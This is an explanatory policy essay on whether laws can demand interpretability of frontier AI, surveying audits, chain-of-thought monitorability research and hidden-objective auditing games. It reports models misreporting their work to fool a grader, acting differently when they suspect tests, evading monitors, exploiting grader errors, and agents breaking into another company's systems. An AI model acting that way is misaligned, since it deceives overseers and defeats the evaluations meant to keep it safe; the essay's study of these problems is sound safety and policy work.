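Anthropic has used interpretability tools in several audits of its own models before release. In its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers suppressed internal representations linked to suspicion of being tested, and the model misbehaved more often. Later work with the Jacobian lens found a similar effect. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens during alignment evaluations, and removing the corresponding representations could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

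Researchers auditing Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026 found out why early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Natural language autoencoders produced descriptions suggesting that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. These descriptions referred to Russian before any plausible clue appeared in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Tracing a fault to its training data allows a developer to remove the cause, and is some of what Hubinger wanted an understanding test to measure.

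In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The autoencoder descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph, made with a separate method, confirmed that it relied more on this earlier calculation than on the tool. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy without planning to deceive anyone. A reader of the transcript alone could not have distinguished this from a deliberate lie.

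The auditors also checked whether the model recognised tests without saying so. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not attempt blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but one internal description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". An evaluator who saw only the transcript would have counted this as good behaviour under realistic conditions.

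Since nobody can observe what the model believed, the researchers checked whether their measure changed as expected. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any token referred to a test. The measure flagged evaluations more often than ordinary use, and rewriting the scenarios to be more realistic lowered the rate. It flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The method seems good enough to warn an evaluator that a behavioural result may be unreliable, but it cannot show how the model would have behaved if it had not suspected a test.

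In Claude Mythos Preview, the tool found reasoning about grading that the model had not written down. The model was told not to use macros (short reusable pieces of code), but it used one anyway and added a line to its script claiming it had not. The tool's descriptions of the model's internal activity mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead the grader.

Most of these successes began with something specific to investigate. Researchers noticed the language switching and the ignored tool results in the models' behaviour, then used internal tools to find the causes. If someone caught the bank's coding agent inserting a flaw, the developer could start in the same way. But if the agent had always behaved well and a regulator asked for proof that it would continue to, the developer would have much less to offer.

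### Two leading teams change their aims

The ambitious goal of interpretability was to reverse-engineer a whole network into parts people could understand. Two of the best-known teams working towards it now prioritise narrower problems.

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, checks that its skills suit the problem, and measures progress with experiments. It prefers a simple probe that solves the problem to an elegant decomposition that does not.

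Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders prompted the change. Earlier in 2025, the team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Ordinary probes did better than classifiers built from autoencoder features, particularly on kinds of request that were absent from the training data. Those are the cases where the features should have helped most if they were the model's real building blocks. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the team's wider judgement that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". These behaviours involve large models, long chains of thought and agents in complex environments, a description that fits the bank's coding agent.

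Anthropic, which has a public interpretability goal for 2027, announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly focused on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It will also continue some basic research.

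Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Real incidents need investigating, often to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Developers also need a substitute for written reasoning as it becomes less informative. Neither team has concluded that full understanding is impossible, and Anthropic has not abandoned the older tools. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) call sparse autoencoders valuable and present a new variety. But neither team now treats a complete account of a frontier model as its main objective, so legislators should not expect one from either soon.

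### The case that neurons are readable after all

Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. In his 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, including evidence he helped publish.

Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, the image model behind many of the early claims. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but he found that 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. He attributes much of the apparent mixing of unrelated concepts to neurons that expand from one concept to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only that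 the neuron detected "iy" and "do it yourself" might think the two were unrelated.

For language models, Cammarata's estimates of how many neurons can be explained are far higher than earlier ones. In 2023, Anthropic researchers studying a tiny model scored the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. A neuron can be active in a positive or negative direction, and Cammarata counts each direction as a "pole". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

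*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, reports more formal tests on a newer Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The model therefore seems to rely mostly on a few strongly active neurons, which leaves less to explain. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could judge with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. In a harder test, the researchers disabled a neuron and substituted activity predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could have been repaired.

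*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports part of the argument. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" in response both to questions about the fourth Gospel and to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. This combination seems arbitrary if one looks only at what activates the neuron. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

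Cammarata warns against taking the 90% figure too literally. It depends on how much weak activity a researcher counts, and on whether closely related meanings count as one job or several. He describes his essay as an informal working hypothesis, and the title of The Information's article, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, indicates that the field has not settled the matter. The tests by Tigges and colleagues are the better reason to take the claim seriously, because they do not depend on anyone's definition of "one job".

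If Cammarata is right, DeepMind's negative results may reveal more about sparse autoencoders than about networks. Researchers would have been studying a poor copy of a network they could have read directly. That would make a thorough understanding of frontier models look more achievable than it did in 2025.

Knowing what each neuron does would not by itself explain a model's behaviour. An agent's decision to change a line of code, for example, depends on many parts of the model working together over many steps. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The unexplained 2–4% could also matter a great deal, since rare and dangerous mechanisms might be among the hardest to describe. Still, neurons are already useful for some safety work. In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours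 in fine-tuned models, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

### Written reasoning

A chain of thought is an appealing source of explanations because anyone can read it. If the bank's coding agent writes "the tests check only this function, so I can skip the other one", an overseer can see the problem without special tools. Developers now commonly use a second model to read an agent's reasoning and actions and flag problems.

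The reasoning may not be faithful, however. To test this, researchers slip a hint into a question, such as a leaked answer, and see whether the hint changes the model's response. If it does, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. In Anthropic's tests of this kind in early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only about a quarter of the time.

An overseer may not need a model's chain of thought to be completely faithful, because an incomplete one can still reveal the behaviour the overseer is looking for. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can work out, from a system's behaviour and other evidence, what it is up to and whether it is working properly. To measure this directly, researchers can choose a behaviour (such as relying on a hint), establish which runs contain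 it, and score how well a monitor picks out those runs.

A model's monitorability score depends on the task and on what the monitor can see. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that wrote out their reasoning with models that reasoned in activations alone. In its hint tests, the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the model reasoned in words. A score on mathematics questions may therefore be of little use for judging a coding agent, and an outside assessor who sees only the text may get a lower score than the developer would.

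Because nobody can test every behaviour directly, developers also track two indirect measures. The first is how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning. A model that can solve hard problems this way relies less on written reasoning that a monitor could read. The second is controllability, which is how well the model can change its written reasoning when told to. Reasoning that a model can easily change is weaker evidence of what it computed.

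In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several leading laboratories described chain-of-thought monitoring as a promising but possibly fragile source of evidence in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. The evidence was still reassuring in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported low controllability across frontier models.

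By the end of 2026, however, the evidence suggested that models would become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they became more intelligent. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, reaches this conclusion using two measures that the researchers call imperfect: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and controllability. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture add to the effect. Later reinforcement learning, and training on text produced by other models, can increase controllability.

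This is awkward for developers, because better text prediction is a central aim of initial training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence of the link and asks every frontier laboratory to publish its own figures, as OpenAI has done. A developer could avoid an architecture that hides reasoning but is unlikely to train a worse model on purpose.

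Results from individual models fit the trend. According to Lindsey, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra than for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers had already complained in September that the model reasoned less in visible text, and that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-authored the 2025 warning.

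AISI has the advantage of working outside the companies whose models it tests. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in AISI's pre-release tests, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what they write, and that other methods cannot yet fully replace the chain of thought. In some tests, newer models also evaded monitoring more often.

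Developers may be able to slow or partly reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains a model to make its chain of thought as informative as possible about its eventual output. The method does not use a monitor's verdicts, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. It substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to read, and improved it in other models. It is not yet known whether the method would keep working on frontier models under the pressures that OpenAI identified.

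An incident in July 2026 showed how much investigators still depend on written reasoning. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and from messages the agents had posted. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and did not find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either, so even a perfect interpretability tool would not have helped.

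## Why can a law not simply require that every large model be interpretable now?

A law could forbid the release of any large AI model unless its developer can explain all of its behaviour. The developer of the bank's coding agent could explain selected episodes but would have to guess at the rest. Critics of such a law have four main objections: nobody can specify exactly what it would require, a short and accurate explanation of a whole model may not exist, nobody can verify that a dangerous mechanism is absent, and a strict rule would amount to a ban on release. Some people accept the last point and want the ban.

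### Specifying the duty

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive. He opposed requiring companies to perform such a scan because the technology barely existed, and wrote that it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He still called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how very powerful systems work.

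A vague duty to make models interpretable can be met with a useless explanation. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a high-risk system's output. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) points out that the article sets no threshold for accuracy and no method of checking. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most, would technically comply. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes a study in which such maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. A provider could therefore meet the duty with a picture that reveals almost nothing about what the model learned.

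A more precisely worded law would run into disagreements among researchers. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) treats an audit as worth commissioning only if two auditors would reach the same conclusion. It finds that the evidence for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as producing a behaviour, does not meet this standard, because defensible differences in analysis change the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that different methods use incompatible metrics and that no standard evaluation exists. Legislators who named one method in a statute would have to choose it without an agreed way to compare it with the others.

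A law that required a particular interpretability method might well pick the wrong one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that when Anthropic set itself a rigid list of requirements in its voluntary safety policy, items that mattered very little could end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A company can rewrite its own policy much faster than a legislature can change a law. A law drafted in 2024 might have required sparse autoencoders, but by the end of 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned to other methods.

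The best reply comes from the same essay. Amodei thinks disclosure is no longer enough, and he proposes mandatory third-party testing for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks in those areas. If a law that names the risks and has a qualified evaluator test for them is specific enough to justify blocking a release, lawmakers could presumably write a duty to understand models in a similar way. But Hubinger expects behavioural tests to fail for one of these risks, loss of control, and Amodei's essay leaves open how an evaluator would test for it.

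Some duties are easy to specify. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to also release a small, open version, trained on the same data and objectives, for outsiders to study. An official could easily check compliance. But the proposal relies on findings from the small model applying to the large one, which is doubtful for some of the most worrying behaviour. For example, a small model may be unable to recognise that it is being tested, so it could not show researchers how the large model behaves when it recognises a test.

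This objection therefore defeats the one-sentence mandate, but legislators can still write a precise duty if they are willing to ask for much less than a complete explanation.

### The length of an explanation

Even if everyone agreed on methods and metrics, a frontier model might be too complicated for any explanation to be both accurate and short enough to read.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, makes this precise. He treats a model as a function that turns inputs into outputs, and an explanation as another function that approximates it. He measures an explanation's length by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. For any permitted error d, there is then a minimum length:

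κ(d) = the length of the shortest explanation whose error is at most d

Suppose a law requires an explanation of at most k bits with an error of at most d. If k is smaller than κ(d), the length in bits of the shortest explanation with an error of at most d, nobody can comply. Rao calls this the regulatory feasibility bound.

Suppose a regulator asks for a report of no more than 100 pages. At 3,000 characters a page and eight bits a character, the report can hold about 2.4 million bits. If the shortest explanation within the permitted error takes a billion bits, no 100-page report can be accurate enough, however well written. The developer would need about 42,000 pages, which is too long for any official to read.

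The bound is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the definition of κ. People can still dispute whether κ is anywhere near that large for a real model at an error a regulator could accept. Hendrycks and Hiscott give an informal reason to think it is. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture its behaviour, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. This is suggestive, but the size of the weights only sets an upper limit on the length needed, since a huge file can contain a simple pattern.

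Rao also proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. An explanation that was wrong on one input in a trillion would be consistent with this theorem, and most regulators would gladly accept it.

A newer proof links the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the model's task. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider only completely faithful explanations, from which a reader could calculate the exact probability of every possible output. Leaving out small terms, they show that on average:

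surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the correct answer

"Surprise" is the number of bits by which the model fails to predict the correct answer, so a good model has a low score. The complexity of the answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question. Someone with a completely faithful explanation of the model can work out how probable the model makes each answer, and then needs only a few more bits to pick out the correct one. The explanation and those extra bits are together enough to produce the answer, so their combined length can't be less than the answer's complexity. The explanation therefore has to be long if the task is complex and the model is good at it.

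The result is weaker than it sounds. A full copy of an answer also counts as a recipe for it, so the shortest recipe is never much longer than the answer. For a model whose answers run to a page, the inequality alone cannot rule out a complete explanation of about a page, though one that short seems implausible. The bound could be much higher if the explanation must also reproduce the model's internal states, and Suzuki and Wang allow for this by counting those states as part of the output. They leave partly faithful explanations to future work, and advise researchers to explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

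Nobody can turn either result into a working test, because no general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. A developer can show that a short, accurate explanation exists by producing one, but failing to find one does not show that none exists. This is a problem for laws like South Korea's, which require explanations only as far as is technically possible, because officials often could not check a developer's claim that an explanation is impossible.

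More importantly, a regulator rarely needs an explanation of everything. It might want to know only whether the coding agent writes worse code when it detects no checks on its work, and the answer could be far shorter than a full account of the agent. Rao recommends duties that specify the relevant inputs, the tolerable error and the acceptable type of explanation for each purpose. For smooth functions, he finds that the length of a complete explanation grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, while an explanation of behaviour near one input can be very short. His proof of the second claim is convincing when the region is so small that a single number approximates the output. For larger regions, the proof does not count the bits needed to store the different values, so the reduction in length is less certain.

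Even with a narrower question, a law would have to choose between the average error and worst-case error that Rao distinguishes. If the agent sabotages code on one input in a billion, an explanation that omits the sabotage would still score very well on average. Hendrycks and Hiscott worry about this kind of loss because compression tends to drop edge cases, where risks often arise. A useful requirement would have to set a worst-case standard for the dangerous inputs, but someone would have to know which inputs those were, and nobody could have listed the RSA-2048 trigger in Hubinger's example.

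### Proving that a mechanism is absent

Suppose the developer searches the coding agent for a mechanism that sabotages code, finds nothing, and reports this to the regulator. The mechanism may be absent, or the search may have missed it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* treats this kind of verification as a central and largely unsolved challenge for regulation.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) he explains why he changed his mind. The usual argument for interpretability, much like Hubinger's, is that internal computations are harder to fake than behaviour. Nanda thinks this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests, even though interpretability has deep problems of its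 own. Its best tools have inherent errors, and even a very thorough search could overlook a deceptive circuit. He asks whether researchers would need to understand 90% of a model, or 99%, or 99.99%, before they could rule one out.

One reader suggested getting around this by running only the part of a model that researchers understood, if they understood 99.9% of it, and leaving out whatever was hidden in the rest. Nanda agreed that this might work under some future, stricter definition of understanding. But he replied that, as researchers use the word now, a reconstruction they believe they understand can still carry information they have not noticed, for instance in the exact values of its activations. He also worried about what might emerge from combining many small rules that each make sense alone. Another reader doubted that any published explanation accounted for more than 20–50% of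 even the tiny part of a model that it covered.

Nanda still wants interpretability research to continue, as part of a portfolio of imperfect methods. He wants it to supply evidence that behavioural tests cannot, with different kinds of errors. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". Nanda is less sure what happens once large numbers of AI systems do the research. That prospect is closer than it was in 2025, since AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions in Goodfire's recent tests.

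Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Hiscott go further and think that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model through its neurons and circuits, is based on a mistaken idea of what a model is. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by tracking each molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. A driver often cannot say why she chose one parking space over the next, because too many small factors contributed. A large model may likewise have no list of steps for researchers to find.

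Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the record of interpretability research. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, but the pattern vanished in another dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of its 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model involved in one task, and a slight change in the task's format made those parts less effective. They conclude that the returns from this research have been "roughly nonexistent".

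That verdict was harsh in May 2025 and is now out of date, because Anthropic's auditors have since traced a fault in Claude Opus 4.6 to its training data. But the warning about patterns that vanish on new data still applies to any certificate based on a fixed set of examples. The critique is also narrower than its title suggests, because Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons at once. That method also looks inside the model, so their argument counts more against a law that requires explanations in terms of neurons and circuits than against one that requires evidence from inside the model.

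A mathematical proof could in principle show that no input produces the forbidden behaviour, but such proofs are difficult for large models. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Benchmarks* that even proving that a language model always starts a new sentence with a capital letter is an NP-complete problem. No known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time. A particular model might be easier than the worst case, but Stanovsky and colleagues judge that existing results fall far short of what a regulator would need.

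If nobody can verify that something is absent from a model, a certificate could do harm by making people less careful. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws lessons from policing, describes explainability for general-purpose AI as a research programme, not a means of assurance. It also warns that these models' outputs create "a compelling illusion of explainability". A police officer who asks a model for its reasons will get fluent ones, whether or not they influenced the answer. Officially certifying such explanations would make the illusion more convincing.

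The best reply is Seth and Sankarapu's point that regulators already rely on evidence with the same defect. Like Hubinger, they argue that good behaviour in tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden objectives. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. By that definition, much of what developers now report about deception is fragile.

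*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) states the underlying problem formally. Let o be everything an auditor records about a model, and z a hidden property, such as whether the agent would sabotage code if nobody were checking. Any theory about the model has the form

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

where p(o) is how often each record occurs and q is the theory's account of what the records mean. One theory can treat a clean record as a sign of honesty, and another can treat it as a sign of careful concealment. Both fit the records perfectly, and more records of the same kind will not separate them. Only further assumptions about how the hidden property relates to the records can do that.

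Looking inside a model gives researchers new kinds of evidence. They can also intervene, for example by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and observing what changes, which makes some theories much harder to defend. But the claim that a pattern of activations means deception is still a theory about the evidence, so interpretability narrows the range of possible explanations without reducing it to one.

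Seth and Sankarapu accept that the strongest objection to their proposal is that it could replace one kind of fragile assurance with another. A developer might even train a model so that the regulator's probe finds nothing wrong. They therefore want developers to support each specific claim with several independent kinds of internal evidence, and to do so voluntarily for now. They think governments should ask developers to prove narrower claims if outside checkers cannot reproduce the evidence.

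It is difficult to prove that a model has no flaws, which is a good reason not to issue a general certificate of safety. A regulator should still consider evidence from inside the model, because otherwise it would have to rely on behaviour alone. Instead of certifying safety, it could require the developer to state what it looked for, how it looked, and how often the same search finds flaws planted on purpose.

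### A rule that works as a ban

If the law requires an explanation that nobody can give, and officials enforce it, no developer can legally release a large model. Critics consider this a decisive objection, though some supporters of strict rules see blocking these releases as the purpose of the law.

Supporters of an immediate requirement argue that a company that cannot show its product is safe should not sell it, and that if nobody can yet pass the test, the problem is the product rather than the test. Klein valued the delay itself, and Hubinger's plan also includes a halt for laboratories that cannot pass. Similarly, Rao argues mathematically that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted capabilities, explanations that people can follow, and negligible error. Lawmakers could accept more error, give up on human-readable explanations, or limit models to a complexity that people can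 still explain. Nanda, who is pessimistic about reliable safeguards for superintelligence by any method, lists not building it as one of the remaining options.

Stanovsky and colleagues make the most developed argument that AI needs stricter treatment than other risky products. Regulators can approve cars and drugs after testing a small sample of situations because a causal theory connects those results to untested situations. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h should also protect them at 30. Doctors can adjust many doses by body weight because pharmacology explains why weight matters. Deep learning has no comparable theory, so good test results are little evidence of how a model will behave on new inputs.

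For example, a regulator might test whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests. If every dangerous request in the test happens to contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do, a model that has only learned to refuse anything containing "help" gets a perfect score. It might then answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". A larger test set would remove this shortcut but could contain others that nobody had noticed.

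Cars and drugs are uncertain too. Stanovsky and colleagues agree, but say that when a drug causes unexpected harm, scientists can correct the theory behind it, whereas deep learning has no theory to correct. The difference is smaller than they suggest. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled account of how it works, relying on trials and experience. Researchers also have partial causal knowledge of some models, from experiments where changing an internal representation changed the answer as predicted.

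Seth and Sankarapu note that aviation and medical regulation work partly because experts know the main ways a product fails and physics or chemistry limits the conditions it will meet. A general-purpose model, by contrast, can receive almost any input. A frontier model can also often recognise a test and may act differently when it does, whereas being in a clinical trial does not by itself change how a patient's liver behaves.

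Even if the argument succeeds, it does not lead to a ban on releasing large models. Stanovsky and colleagues want regulators to look at how a model is used and ignore its internals. Where a malfunction would be too serious, as in medical devices and border control, they would ban autonomous AI and require a human to oversee every decision, however well the model scored. For low-risk uses such as games and spam filters, they would require warning labels like those on cigarettes. The bank could keep both its systems under the stricter rule if a loan officer decided each application and an engineer approved each change to the code. But people who approve a machine's suggestions all day tend to stop reading them, a risk that Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge. The risk would be greater with an agent that writes more code than its supervisors can read.

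A ban on release would not apply to a model that a developer uses only in-house, where an agent that evades oversight could do serious damage. If the ban covered every large model, it would also block many that nobody considers dangerous. Officials under pressure to allow those models might start to accept weak explanations, and developers of dangerous models could then submit equally weak ones.

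People who want a moratorium could argue for one openly, and the public could then debate its scope and the conditions for lifting it. An impossible explainability test would produce the same halt with less debate. Supporters' best reply is that the halt would end for any developer who learns to pass the test. That works only if the test can be passed, and a test that requires developers to explain all of a model's behaviour cannot. The reply is most persuasive for models that could cause a catastrophe, where a long delay may be justified, but a blanket mandate would delay all other large models just as long.

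## What could a workable standard test?

No developer could pass a test that covered everything a frontier model does, but a narrower test might be passable and still useful to a regulator. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, the 2023 post that proposed an understanding test, Hubinger considered three candidates: predicting what a model will do, finding flaws that someone else has hidden in it, and causal scrubbing, which checks an explanation against the model's internal computations. He judged all three insufficient, and he wanted any test to measure the worst case because an average over ordinary inputs has the same weakness as a behavioural test.

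Researchers have since run prediction tests and flaw-finding exercises on hundreds of models, which has made the weaknesses of both much clearer. Two other candidates, which Hubinger did not consider, are a standard for monitorability and a written safety argument in which the developer states its assumptions.

### Predicting what the model will do

A developer who understands the bank's coding agent should be able to predict how it will behave. In 2023 the alignment researcher Alex Turner turned this idea into a very strict test. The government would supply a few hundred prompts, and the developer, without running the model, would predict the probability of each possible next token. For the prompt "In the year 2042, humans finally", the developer might predict 4% for "unlocked" and 1.5% for "achieved".

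Officials would then run the model and average the logarithmic errors. If the developer predicted 4% and the model gave 2%, the error would be ln(0.04/0.02), or about 0.69. The error would be the same if the developer predicted 40% and the model gave 20%. The developer would pass if its average error was below a set limit, which regulators could lower over time.

Turner liked that this would give developers a reason to build predictable models and make small updates to well-understood models easy to approve. He expected nobody to pass for a long time, and welcomed the delay. He thought even a toy language model with two layers and 6.3 million weights was probably out of reach without serious new research.

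Hubinger objected that developers could predict a model's behavior without understanding the model, by training a similar one and watching what it did. Turner had tried to prevent this by banning any helper AI whose outputs the developer could not predict equally well. The ban does not answer another of Hubinger's objections, that a deceptive model might imitate ordinary web text because training rewards that. A developer who is good at predicting web text would then predict the model accurately until the model detected a chance to act on its real goal, and nobody can include that moment in the test.

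Turner replied that developers would have to work out much of the model's internal structure to predict exact probabilities. Examiners could also edit the model's activations and ask developers to predict the result, which they could not do from knowledge of web text alone. But he conceded that passing the test could not by itself show that a model was safe.

He later withdrew his endorsement altogether, for a different reason. He had stopped believing that initial training on text produces deceptive models, so he no longer thought it inherently dangerous to train very large ones. That doesn't affect how well the test measures understanding. The ban on helpers has become a bigger problem since then, because AI agents now do a lot of interpretability research and the ban would exclude most of that work.

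Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, suggests a more practical version. A developer would first submit its model and test results to a regulator. The regulator would write new tests of the same kind with more varied inputs, and describe them to the developer's staff in a monitored room where they cannot run the model. The staff would then predict whether the model will succeed at each task. If they predict poorly, the regulator could demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block release until the developer's predictions improve.

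Scoring is harder than it looks. If the coding agent succeeds at 90% of tasks, a developer who always answers "yes" will be right 90% of the time. Chan therefore suggests comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. One could score the developer by the share of the control group's errors that it avoids:

(developer's accuracy − control group's accuracy) / (100% − control group's accuracy)

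A developer with 94% accuracy against a control group's 90% would score 40%, because it gained 4 of the 10 percentage points available. The control group should now include AI forecasters as well as people. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that language models struggled to predict exact benchmark scores before anyone ran the experiments, but could usefully indicate which benchmarks would be harder.

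The simplest way to cheat is to run the tests in secret, so the staff need a monitored room. A developer might also exaggerate what its model can do if the regulator punishes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind the predictions, or penalising developers who repeatedly overestimate. He also questions whether the predictions are needed at all, since the regulator might learn as much by running more tests instead.

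The best experimental evidence suggests that studying a model's internals only slightly improves predictions of its behavior. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted 90 more. For models trained to give no explanation, the agent got 75.0% right without any tools. The best interpretability tool, which estimates how much each fact influenced the decision, raised this to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable improvement. When the rule depended on four facts, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not much better than chance.

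When the researchers had trained the model to explain itself honestly, asking for its reasons gave 81.8% prediction accuracy, higher than any tool. When they had trained it to give false reasons, asking reduced accuracy to 73.1%, below the score without tools. A developer could therefore do well on a prediction test just by believing an honest model, but would find out too late that another model was lying.

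These models had only two billion weights, and their rules were short enough to fit on an index card. The researchers argue that tools that perform poorly in such easy conditions are unlikely to do better in a real audit. For now, a developer's score on a prediction test would mostly reflect what the developer had learned from the model's behaviour.

### Finding planted flaws

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The exercise has a known correct answer, unlike a search for flaws in an ordinary model.

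Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known example. The researchers invented 52 errors that an automated grader might make when scoring a chatbot's answers, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contained chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that graders made these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them and hide its reasons. The model also exploited the other five, which suggested it had acquired a general goal of pleasing the grader.

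Four teams received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, all by finding the training documents that described the grader's errors. The fastest did so in 90 minutes with one researcher. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

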